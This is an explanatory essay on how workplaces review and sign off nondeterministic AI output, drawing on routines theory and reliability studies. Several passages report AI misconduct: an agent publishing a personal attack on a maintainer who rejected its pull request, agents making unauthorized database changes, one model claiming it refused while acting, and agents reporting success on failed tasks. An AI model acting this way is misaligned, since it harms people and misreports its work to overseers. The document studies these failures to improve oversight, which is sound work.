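# How workplaces review and sign off AI work that varies from run to run, and whether the checking lasts

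## What an organizational routine is and what a language model changes in it

An organizational routine is a repeated, recognizable pattern of actions that several people carry out together, such as hiring, loan approval or code review. In many routines, one person checks another's work before anyone uses it. Some of that work is now done by language models, which are programs that have learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and produce new text piece by piece. Some is done by AI agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or editing files. One execution of such a system on one request is called a run. Two runs on the same request can produce different results, a property that engineers call nondeterminism. Workplaces designed most of their checking steps for work done by people, and it is an open question whether those steps still catch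 errors in AI work after months of use.

For example, a consulting firm might send each client a monthly report. An analyst drafts it from the client's sales figures. A reviewer reads the draft and checks some of the numbers, then sends it back if something looks wrong and otherwise approves it.

### The routine in principle and the routine in practice

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter put patterns like this at the center of their theory of the firm in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They defined routines as the regular and predictable behavior patterns of firms. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, identify three roles that routines play in the book. Routines work like genes because they determine which firms survive competition. They are the organization's memory because a firm retains what it knows by doing it. They are also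 truces between people whose interests differ. The client report shows the last two roles. The reviewer's habit of re-adding the totals may not be in any manual, and it lasts only as long as somebody keeps doing it. The analyst wants the report out and the reviewer wants to avoid embarrassing phone calls, so they have settled on the usual half hour of checking.

This picture emphasizes stability, and Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) note that a number of scholars went on to compare routines to computer programs. Martha Feldman set out to study what makes routines so stable, but found that most of the ones she observed were changing. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) describes about 1,750 hours spent over four years with the student housing department of a large state university. At the end of each year, staff inspected rooms for damage, often after the students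 had left. Parents paid the bills without fuss, which the building directors disliked because they thought students should be responsible for the state of their own rooms. One director drew up an inventory that staff and residents filled in together at the start of the year and reviewed before the residents moved out. Other directors adopted it in the second year of the study, and all of them used it by the end of the fourth. The halls still closed every spring, but the closing routine changed as people responded to how the last one had turned out.

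Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, turned such observations into a theory. They separate the routine in principle (the "ostensive" aspect), which is the shared idea of how the work goes, from the routine in practice (the "performative" aspect), which is what particular people do at a particular time and place. At the consulting firm, the routine in principle is that a second person checks every report, perhaps following a written procedure. The routine in practice is what the reviewer did with one client's draft last Tuesday. A routine needs both, because people rely on the shared idea to recognize and repeat the pattern, and reports get produced only when someone does the work.

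What people do can differ from the written procedure without leaving much of a trace. Feldman and colleagues describe Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of an office procedure for filing in triplicate, which had seven clearly defined steps. Staff had to improvise to complete it, and they made sure it would look as if they had followed the sequence. A completed checklist is therefore weak evidence of how anyone did the checking.

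In the housing department, somebody had an idea and acted on it, but a routine can also change without anyone intending it. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016) write in *Beyond Routines as Things* that people may vary a routine without noticing, and that a variation can stick because it is easier or more familiar, whether or not anyone could explain why. They also warn that not all variation is change. A reviewer who spends forty minutes on a complicated client and fifteen on a simple one is performing the same routine. If fifteen minutes gradually becomes what "checking a report" means at the firm, the routine has changed, even if the written procedure stays the same.

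### What the reviewer relies on

The reviewer reads the analyst's work for half an hour rather than redoing it, which would take about as much work as the original analysis. This reading works as a check because the reviewer knows things that are not on the page. Feldman and Rafaeli argue that people who perform routines together build up connections and shared understandings, and a two-person check depends heavily on these.

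Suppose the analyst is careful with arithmetic and careless with dates. After a few months the reviewer checks the dates first. If a growth figure looks odd, the reviewer can ask about it, and the answer either explains the figure or shows that the analyst was confused. Mistakes also recur, so an analyst who has mixed up net and gross sales will probably do it again until somebody explains the difference, and probably not afterwards. Finally, the analyst can get into trouble. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and may then face consequences. Here the analyst is the actor and the reviewer is a very small forum.

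Now suppose the firm gives the drafting to a language model and leaves the reviewer in place.

Reviewers can still know some of the drafter's habits when the drafter is a model. People who use a model daily learn some of its tendencies, but these hold only loosely from run to run and can shift overnight with a vendor update, which doesn't happen with a human analyst. *Knowledge With an Asterisk* (Andersson, 2026), an essay on why organizations find AI hard to use, lists some of what an output depends on, including the wording of the request, the randomness setting and the vendor's latest update.

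Reviewers can still ask a model why a figure looks odd, and it will always answer, but this is less useful than it seems. The answer is another output, produced in the same way as the draft, and does not necessarily describe how the figure came about. An AI engineer whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with traditional software, where one can say that line 300 of a specific file caused the problem. The model's answer may still help if it leads the reviewer to a source they can open. Agents can also provide a log of every step, which human colleagues rarely do. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, observes that such logs make patterns of work unusually visible, though they record what happened without explaining why.

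Mistakes also become harder to predict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistent outcomes across repeated attempts from consistent steps, and notes that varying steps complicate compliance audits and change how the agent fails. A reviewer who finds no errors in May's draft therefore has less reason to expect none in June's. An analyst who is taught the difference between net and gross sales can apply it the next month, but explaining it to the model usually affects only the current conversation, unless somebody writes the lesson into the model's standing instructions or stored memory. Part of the routine may then sit in a text file that perhaps only one employee has ever read. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) uses the term "rule debt" for what builds up when decision rules move into AI systems where nobody owns or tests them.

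A language model that drafts a report cannot be held responsible for it. As an engineering manager told Nguyen and colleagues, "We cannot put an algorithm to jail." They go further and argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable for as long as the arrangement lasts, however hard anyone tries. That seems right about the model but too strong about the consulting firm, where the reviewer and whoever chose the model are still present. But of the two people who could once answer for the report, the drafter and the reviewer, only the reviewer remains, and the reviewer did not write it.

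### Program, colleague, language model

Firms used machines to produce parts of their reports long before language models. A spreadsheet formula, like a model, has no conscience or reputation, but it caused less difficulty because an ordinary program gives the same output for the same input. Andersson argues that organizations depend on this repeatability more than they realize, because it lets them defend a decision afterwards by pointing to the specification and saying they followed the procedure.

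| | Fixed program | Human colleague | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request twice | Same output | Similar output, some variation | Wording and substance can both differ |
| Mistakes | Repeat exactly until someone fixes the code | Recur in ways co-workers learn | Follow loose tendencies and are harder to anticipate |
| Asking why | A programmer can trace the cause | The person can explain and take follow-up questions | Gives a fluent answer that may not describe the cause |
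| After a correction | The fault is gone | The person usually remembers | Lasts only if someone stores it or retrains the model |
| Who answers for errors | The program's owner or maker | The colleague and their manager | The people who supply, deploy, review or sign |

Workplaces test a program before use and then mostly leave it alone. They read a new colleague's drafts closely and relax as a good record builds up. Neither habit works as well for a language model, because a single test shows only what the model did on that run, and the next update may change the tendencies behind a good record.

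How much this matters depends on what else in the workplace would expose a mistake. Andersson contrasts software development, where teams can run the code and it often fails visibly, with municipal social services, where errors accumulate unnoticed and later surface as a scandal. The client report resembles social services, because a wrong growth figure looks just like a right one.

People sometimes call these systems colleagues or teammates anyway. For *Organizing Around AI*, Jha and Ansari (2025) interviewed engineers and managers and found two patterns of use. In one, AI amplifies the verifiable core of a person's job. In the other, it takes over the chores around that core, such as summarizing and sorting. The pattern affects how capable and how human the tool seems to its user.

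Liu calls agentic AI a partial analogue of human organization, because groups of agents also have to divide up work, hand over results and detect errors before they spread, all problems that organization theory has studied at length. A manager who thinks of the model as a new hire will at least expect to read its work, but may also wrongly expect it to have what a colleague normally brings to the job. In Liu's account, an agent assigned to review does so because its prompt and permissions call for it, and it has no professional standing to protect. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks across seven ways of organizing agents and also ran real models on software repair, legal review and other work. Designs that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information, or discussion among agents that shared the same errors. Liu presents this as evidence about a mechanism, not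 as an estimate of how often the effect would occur in a real office.

Treating a system as a person can also shift the blame. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, that submitted a pull request (a proposed software change that someone must approve before it is merged) to the Python library matplotlib. The review step worked and the change was rejected, but the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on one of the library's maintainers. There was nobody to complain to, because the agent had a human-seeming identity online and nobody could identify its operator for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

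### Less checking and worse checking

Review means examining an output to find errors before anyone uses it. Sign-off means that a named person formally approves the output and accepts responsibility for it. Either can happen without the other, as when someone signs a form without reading it. *Communicative Infrastructures for Organisational AI* argues that an approval acquires its meaning only when an identifiable actor in a recognized role issues it. A model therefore does not sign off its own draft by adding "checked and approved" at the end.

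The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that review stops, and the errors that get through are escaped errors. Several things can lower the catch rate when a machine writes the draft. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a reviewer with the client's invoice open sees a different total in the draft and accepts the draft's figure. Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it has usually been right, and a complacent reviewer never opens the invoice. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated prompt, as when the reviewer clicks "approve" on the fortieth request of the day without taking in what it says. The goal is calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system is on the task. For the client report, that might mean a quick check of the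 arithmetic and a careful reading of every claim about the client's market.

Calibrated trust can justify less checking over time, so a drop in checking doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. If the firm moves to a better model, or openly decides to read only one in five of its low-risk reports, it has changed the routine in principle. The decision may be bad, but people can see it and challenge it. Oversight erosion, by contrast, happens when a review step formally stays in place but its catch rate falls over time.

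The approval rate, the figure managers can get most easily, doesn't show whether the model has improved or the reviewer is missing more errors. Suppose the reviewer sent back 20 of every 100 drafts in January and sends back 5 in June, so that approvals have risen from 80 to 95 percent. Perhaps the model has improved, and only 5 drafts in 100 now contain an error. If the reviewer stops all 5, the catch rate is 100 percent. Or perhaps 20 in 100 still contain an error and the reviewer stops only 5 of them, a catch rate of 25 percent. Reading time doesn't settle the question, because practiced reviewers read faster. Somebody has to count errors independently of the reviewer, for instance by thoroughly rereading a sample of approved drafts.

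A catch rate can also fall while reviewers read as carefully as before. If a new model stops making obvious mistakes but still makes subtle ones, reviewers will catch a smaller share of its mistakes. This is still oversight erosion under the definition above, though fewer errors may get through in total.

Research on how organizations build AI into their routines offers little evidence so far about which of these is happening. *Design Affordances of Generative AI in Routines* (Juell-Skielse, Askenas and Hjalmarsson Jordanius, 2025) examines four cases of deliberate redesign and leaves to future work how people then carry out the redesigned routines, which is where erosion would show. The people doing the checking may not notice erosion. In the housing department people repaired a routine when they saw it turn out badly, and Feldman traces change in routines to such reactions. But reviewers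 see only the errors they catch, and a report with a missed error looks fine to them until a client complains.

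## Why the same request gives different answers, and what this does to checking

When a client complains about a wrong growth figure, the natural first step is to send the model the same request again and see whether the mistake recurs. Often it doesn't, and several mechanisms can cause this. A firm can switch off some of them, though doing so has drawbacks, but it can't switch off the others.

### Sampling and temperature

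A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this step as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called temperature. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the chance of picking token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens. The higher the temperature, the more even these chances become, so the most likely token is picked less often.

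Suppose the sales table is confusing, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "rose" a 60 percent chance and "fell" a 40 percent chance of following the words "Sales in March". It will then write "fell" in about four reports out of ten. At a temperature of 0.5, the chances become 69 and 31 percent. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so every report should say that sales rose, even if they did not.

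Setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation isn't always possible. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that some reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, don't allow it. A temperature of zero can also make the work worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents by giving three models 500 software repair tasks, ten times each, under various settings. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4 percent at zero. Devstral-2 did equally well at its usual low temperature and at zero.

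### Other people's requests

Even at temperature zero, the output varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's calculations contain enormous numbers of such sums, and the server's load can change their order.

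Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The probabilities behind one user's report therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the service. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts directly and found them negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The shifts usually don't change the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can reverse their order. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), "know" was about six percentage points more likely than "have" in one run and a hundredth of a point less likely in another.

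Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition changes because parallel processes finish at different times. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Its engineers repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on the same graphics chip and got identical results. A server that receives the same set of requests will also return the same answers, but no single user controls the other requests. The experiments in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* fit the lab's account well enough, since they varied batch size along with the type and number of chips.

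Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Both are true, so the responses did not contradict each other where they first diverged.

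The fix was to rewrite the relevant operations so that the sums always run in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement. A firm that runs its own model can accept this slowdown to get identical outputs, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the vendor to offer the option.

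Storing numbers with more digits also helps. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero under twelve hardware and batch configurations. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across configurations at the usual 16-bit precision, and did not vary at 32-bit. For the two models without long intermediate working, the standard deviation was below 2 points even at 16-bit. The problem also occurs in larger and newer systems. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail.

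### Wording, context and updates

So far the request has been exactly the same each time, which is rare in an office. One analyst asks for a "summary of the client's March sales" and another for a "write-up". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested agents with five paraphrases of each task and found that sensitivity to wording differed widely between models. Most of the same models coped well when the researchers made the agents' tools time out or return errors.

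An agent's results can also depend on context. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate an ordinary desktop by clicking and typing. When they made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61 to 56 percent. Another model, Kimi, was hardly affected.

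Some apparent randomness comes from unclear instructions. "Growth" in the client report could mean growth since last month or since the same month last year, and a model may interpret it differently from one run to the next. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote task descriptions to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's share of tasks completed three times out of three rose from 45 to 58 percent, and Claude's from 61 to 67 percent. The rewriters could look at the scoring scripts, so an office shouldn't expect quite as large a gain, but clearer instructions are also the easiest remedy available.

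A vendor's update changes the probabilities themselves. Even when the model stays the same, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that new driver or library versions can alter the numerical behavior of the machines it runs on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the model, prompts, tools, memory and checking steps behind each run, so that people can trace a changed outcome to its cause. They can't trace it to an unannounced update this way, because the recorded configuration is the same before and after.

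Testing can reveal an update, but only with many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an unchanged agent's score on the 500 tasks moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs they looked at. They calculate that detecting a real change of 2 points takes about nine full runs of each version. A consulting firm with twenty test reports would notice only a large shift.

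### How one early difference changes an agent's whole run

An agent picks thousands of tokens in a run, and the result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which a model had to make a small addition to Django, a widely used web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched a single file and inserted the code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and completed the task.

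Runs typically split this early. In their data, the runs first differed within the first 1 percent of their length. For DeepSWE-preview, the median split came at token 5 at its normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, so the zero setting delayed the split but didn't prevent it. Runs also vary in how much input they use. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave an agent the same prompt and the same code ten times, and the run that used the most input typically used about 2.5 times as much as the run that used the least.

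### How often agents succeed every time

Benchmarks usually report the average success rate per run. Some now also report the share of tasks that an agent completes on every one of several attempts, which is closer to what a workplace needs. The largest recent measurement is *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which ran 18 models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A program reset the records before each attempt and then checked that the right entries, and no others, had changed.

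| System | Source | Attempts per task | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% |

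Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks on all twenty attempts. If it had the same 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about 3 tasks in 10,000. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in the other half. Kimi-K3's average was only nine points lower, but its results varied far more from run to run, which a buyer would have missed by comparing only averages.

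Averages over many tasks are much steadier than results on single tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web programming benchmark, repeated its whole evaluation three times. Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, while the gaps between tiers of models were 0.05 or more. Managers see the average score while reviewers see one run at a time, which may be why they form different impressions of the same system.

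Newer models are not reliably more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models released over about two years and finds that overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy improved greatly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of doing a task.

### What a clean trial can establish

If a system gets a task right 95 percent of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that all ten runs in a trial succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The system will therefore pass a ten-run trial more often than not. For twenty runs, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

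The calculation can also be reversed to find the highest failure rate compatible with n clean runs at 95 percent confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After twenty clean runs, the failure rate could still be almost 14 percent. After a single clean run, which is what most people mean when they say they tried it and it worked, it could be as high as 95 percent. Lowering the limit to 5 percent takes 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299.

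The number 299 is also how many outputs a reviewer has to examine to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure when 1 percent of them fail. If the consulting firm has 25 clients, it produces 300 reports a year, so a reviewer who recognizes every error needs about a year to be fairly sure of seeing one. A reviewer who catches only half of them needs 598 reports, or about two years.

These calculations hold only if the runs are independent, the configuration stays fixed and the test cases resemble the real ones. An update changes the configuration, so the count of clean runs restarts at zero.

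*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested how often a single trial misses dangerous behavior. Nine models worked on simulated company databases in 2,128 runs, and a program compared each database before and after the run to find irreversible changes outside the task. One task required the agent to wait for a change advisory board to approve an alteration. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made an unauthorized change in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84 percent of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. No model caused damage on every run of any task.

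Khurdi built the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the study can't show how common such behavior is in ordinary work. It does show that even a capable model can behave dangerously in some runs and not in others. The UK AI Security Institute gave several models the same cybersecurity challenge, and according to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs.

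Khurdi concludes that testing before deployment cannot certify an agent and that control has to happen each time the agent is about to commit a change. This goes a little too far, because repeated testing puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and a limit of 1 or 2 percent may be enough for a draft that somebody will read anyway. But for an agent that can delete records, 299 clean runs would still be compatible with one disaster in every hundred runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), written for an industry that expects reproducible results, proposes repeated runs with minimum acceptable results set in advance, and more runs where mistakes would be more serious. Setting the minimum in advance matters because a team that has already seen 18 successes out of 20 can easily persuade itself that 18 is enough.

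### What changes for the reviewer

Variation between runs makes mistakes harder to investigate. If an error occurs in 5 percent of runs, the firm has to repeat the request 59 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again, and the second occurrence may have a different cause. The firm therefore has to keep the original output and the log of the run, which are the main evidence. The agent's own account of the run can be wrong. In Khurdi's study, the model Llama 3.3 70B made the unauthorized change in 12 of 16 runs while its output stated that it had refused, so a reviewer who read only that account would have recorded those runs as safe refusals.

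Two reviewers can also end up judging different texts. People used to ordinary programs may expect a second run to reproduce the first, so a manager who wants a second opinion on the March report might generate it again and find nothing wrong, even though the client has the first version. The second opinion is useful only if both people read the same stored text.

Past errors were a poor guide to future ones in *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tested twelve models on emergency procedures in a simulated aircraft cockpit, three times per task. For ten of the models, more than half of the required steps left out in a failed run were carried out in at least one of the other two runs. A reviewer who learned from one run that the model forgets a certain step would often look for the mistake in the wrong place next time. Unpredictable errors give a reviewer less idea of where to look, though they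 might in principle keep the reviewer more alert.

Reviewers can still learn from experience which kinds of work a system does well, but they should put less trust in their memory of the particular mistakes it makes. In the same study, about 31 percent of model-task pairings had mixed results. In the other 69 percent, the model succeeded all three times or failed all three times. *Bank-World* (2026) shows a similar pattern on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each. In one setting, a Claude Opus model passed 6 tasks every time, 11 some of the time, and 8 never.

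### Repeating the request as a check

Insisting on identical output would not be enough, because a model that always takes the most likely token will repeat a wrong growth figure as consistently as a right one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three smaller agents as deterministic as they could, using temperature zero and software that removed the effect of batch size. Two of the agents then completed more tasks three times out of three, but the third got worse, falling from 22 to 17 percent. Identical output helps a firm investigate a mistake, because the firm can replay the run. It gives little assurance about next month's report, which is a new request because it will have different sales figures.

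Variation can even help, because repeated requests often produce a correct answer at least once. Qwen3.8-27B completed only 11 percent of Li and colleagues' tasks every time, but 89 percent at least once in twenty attempts. Knowing which attempt is correct is difficult, however. Li and colleagues observed that many failed attempts ended without any visible problem, sometimes with a report of success. An analyst who keeps regenerating a draft until it looks right may therefore still accept one that is wrong.

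It is better to use repetition to compare the answers. The analyst sends the same request five times and lists the growth figure from each report. If all five agree, the figure gets the normal check. If they differ, someone checks the sales data. The comparison has to be about substance, since 80 differently worded biographies may contain the same facts. Comparing substance is easy for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but takes more work for a page of commentary.

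Comparing runs catches occasional errors much better than frequent ones. Suppose the model gets a figure right in 80 percent of runs, but the reviewer's draft contains a wrong one. Even if every wrong run produced the same number, the chance that four further runs would all repeat it is 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600, so comparison would catch nearly every such error. Now suppose the model gets the figure wrong in 95 percent of runs, perhaps because the client's data file leaves out one shop. Four further runs will all repeat the wrong number 81 percent of the time, so comparison will catch the error only 19 percent of the time. If the model always gives the same wrong number, comparison will never catch it, and five matching answers may make the reviewer more confident in the mistake.

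Errors that persist across runs are common enough to matter. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task in one category that they got right on all three attempts, and at least one agent got none of the 18 tasks right on any attempt. If an agent fails in three different ways, comparing the runs would still reveal a problem. But when the cause is in the source data or a misleading instruction, every run starts from the same fault.

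Repeating a request is also awkward when the system acts instead of drafting, because an agent asked five times to issue a refund could issue five refunds. Researchers avoid this by resetting the database before each attempt. A workplace can instead ask the agent for several proposals and carry out one refund. Comparing the proposals only shows whether they match, so someone still has to check the refund against the customer's order.

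## How workplaces settle who checks AI output and how closely

A firm that uses a model to draft refunds or client reports needs someone with the time to compare the output with the records. Installing the model doesn't determine who checks the output or how carefully.

Barley (1986), in *Technology as an occasion for structuring*, found something similar when he compared two hospitals, code-named Urban and Suburban, that had begun using the same kind of CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Traditionally, radiologists (the doctors who interpret the images) gave instructions to technologists (the staff who operate the machines). The scanner upset this order because it required skills that many radiologists didn't have. Technologists at Suburban came to make many of the routine decisions about scans, while radiologists at Urban kept much more control. The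 scanners were the same, so they can't explain the difference. People worked out the new arrangement over months of small exchanges about who asked whom for directions, and it mattered who already knew more about the machine.

Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analyzed Barley's study and reinterpreted its result, but also notes that several studies have found the same technology having very different consequences in very similar organizations. This seems true of AI too, since departments of a single hospital can differ in whether their doctors question AI findings. Workplaces also have more to work out with a language model than they did with a scanner, because the same model can draft letters, summarize contracts and write code, and each task may need a different reviewer.

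### How a checking habit forms

People tend to form checking habits before anyone writes a rule. They try the system on their own tasks and develop their own rules of thumb about what they can hand over. Some of these rules spread when an error embarrasses somebody, and eventually a manager may write them down. Each available study covers part of this sequence, and none follows a single workplace all the way through.

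*Enacting Large Language Models at Work* (Klenk, 2026), a master's thesis, follows seven employees of a small German electronics manufacturer from June to mid-August 2025, using fourteen hours of shadowing and about four hours of interviews. The employees started by trial and error, then settled on reusable prompt templates and ways of structuring a task before giving it to the model. Usually, an employee framed the task, the model wrote a draft, and the employee checked and refined it. But the division of labor never became fixed, because people took work back whenever the model made something up or got the formatting wrong.

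Checking that develops this way depends on which mistakes people notice. An employee who spots an invented fact will probably read the next draft more carefully, but one who misses it has no reason to. Klenk warns that plausible output can make employees look expert in subjects they don't understand. They are least likely to spot invented facts in those subjects.

Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no verification, and others to mean a light check.

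The engineers tended to delegate throwaway code and tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained or boring. They kept design decisions and work that required knowledge of the organization. One engineer rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Some people also delegated simple tasks in areas they knew little about, which saved a lot of time but made it hard for them to judge the result. Others used Claude only where they fully understood what it was doing. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, like the work of a very talented junior engineer, and that only an experienced person would have recognized as a problem.

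These rules changed as people gained confidence. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 transcripts of coding sessions from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest chain of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The models also improved over this period, so these changes don't show that the engineers had become careless. The survey's answers were not anonymous, enthusiastic users were probably more likely to respond, and the models of summer 2025 are now several generations old.

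One person's rule of thumb protects only their own work, but a conspicuous failure can spread the lesson to others. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. These companies are Anthropic's own customers, and presumably found the product worth paying for. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, mentions a chief investment officer who discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions. A story like this is easy to retell and gives colleagues something specific to look for. But a model's mistakes vary between runs, so colleagues also have to learn the more general habit of checking where the inputs came from.

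People have less reason to share their successes. In one story Huxiu retells, two partners at a law firm called in a legal assistant named Mark to discuss his use of AI. Mark expected to be fired, but the partners wanted to know how he wrote his prompts, because his letters were better than his colleagues'. He didn't want to tell anyone. Other employees kept quiet so they wouldn't lose the time they saved, and they had some reason to worry. Of the AI uses for which interviewees described a clear benefit, 55 percent increased the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs, and 7 percent directly benefited employees. This secrecy also affects checking, because a manager who doesn't know that a letter came from a model will read it as a person's work, and a colleague who has learned where the model goes wrong has no opportunity to warn anyone.

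Turning private rules into shared ones takes a lot of work, and MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) describes what happens when nobody supports that work. Katherine Kellogg, Batia Wiesenfeld and Arvind Karunakaran spent two years studying a corporate law firm and an academic medical center. Both gave employees training and a secure environment for developing AI tools for the whole organization. The law firm's teams worked on legal research, and the medical center's teams worked on discharge summaries that patients could understand. On top of their normal jobs, the subject experts had to find out what the AI could do reliably, review its outputs with other departments, and adapt their tools every time the models changed.

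At the law firm, more than 80 percent of these experts eventually dropped out. They gradually stopped doing the testing and refining rather than refusing to take part. The firm ended up using three AI tools across the organization, while the medical center had 141.

The medical center kept running workshops after the initial training, required clear documentation, and assigned technical specialists to its most important projects. Its teams had common scoring guides for judging outputs and forums for comparing experiences. It formally screened tools for risk and helped staff connect them to existing systems. It included work on AI in job descriptions and counted it in performance evaluations and promotions. At the law firm, many participants said their work on AI wasn't reflected in reviews or pay decisions.

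The researchers found no meaningful differences between the two organizations in readiness for AI, access to technology, regulatory constraints or how well AI suited their problems. A comparison of two organizations can't show which kind of support mattered most, and other differences may also have contributed. For example, lawyers often bill by the hour, which could make unpaid testing harder to sustain. The number of tools in use doesn't measure how well people check the output. But the experts who left the law firm's projects were the most able to recognize a wrong answer, and without them a checking rule written in the first year would soon be out of date.

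A written rule can be short. Klenk recommends specifying which inputs the model needs, what it should produce, which checks are mandatory before anyone uses the result, and which tasks must stay with people. At the consulting firm, the rule might require the analyst to compare every total with the client's sales data and a second person to look up every claim about the client's market, though the second person may skip this in a busy month.

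### Who decides, who answers and where people can step in

Many organizations begin with the principle of a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in or supervises what the AI does. The principle doesn't specify what that person decides or when. *Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026) studied how eight organizations, some in regulated industries, apply it to generative AI. The paper treats the principle as a way to distribute the right to decide, responsibility for the result and opportunities to intervene, and it identifies three common arrangements.

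In AI Recommendation, the person who will use the AI's suggestion verifies it. In AI-Supported Work, people do the core of the task and the AI contributes within structured checkpoints. In AI-Led Workflows, the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at certain gates and handle exceptions.

| | AI Recommendation | AI-Supported Work | AI-Led Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Suggests a growth figure or a paragraph when asked | Fills in agreed parts of a report that the analyst writes | Collects the data, writes the report and prepares the email |
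| Who decides | The analyst, for each suggestion | The analyst, throughout | The model between gates, a manager at each gate |
| Who answers for errors | The analyst who used the suggestion | The analyst, as author | The manager who approved the report, and whoever set up the workflow |
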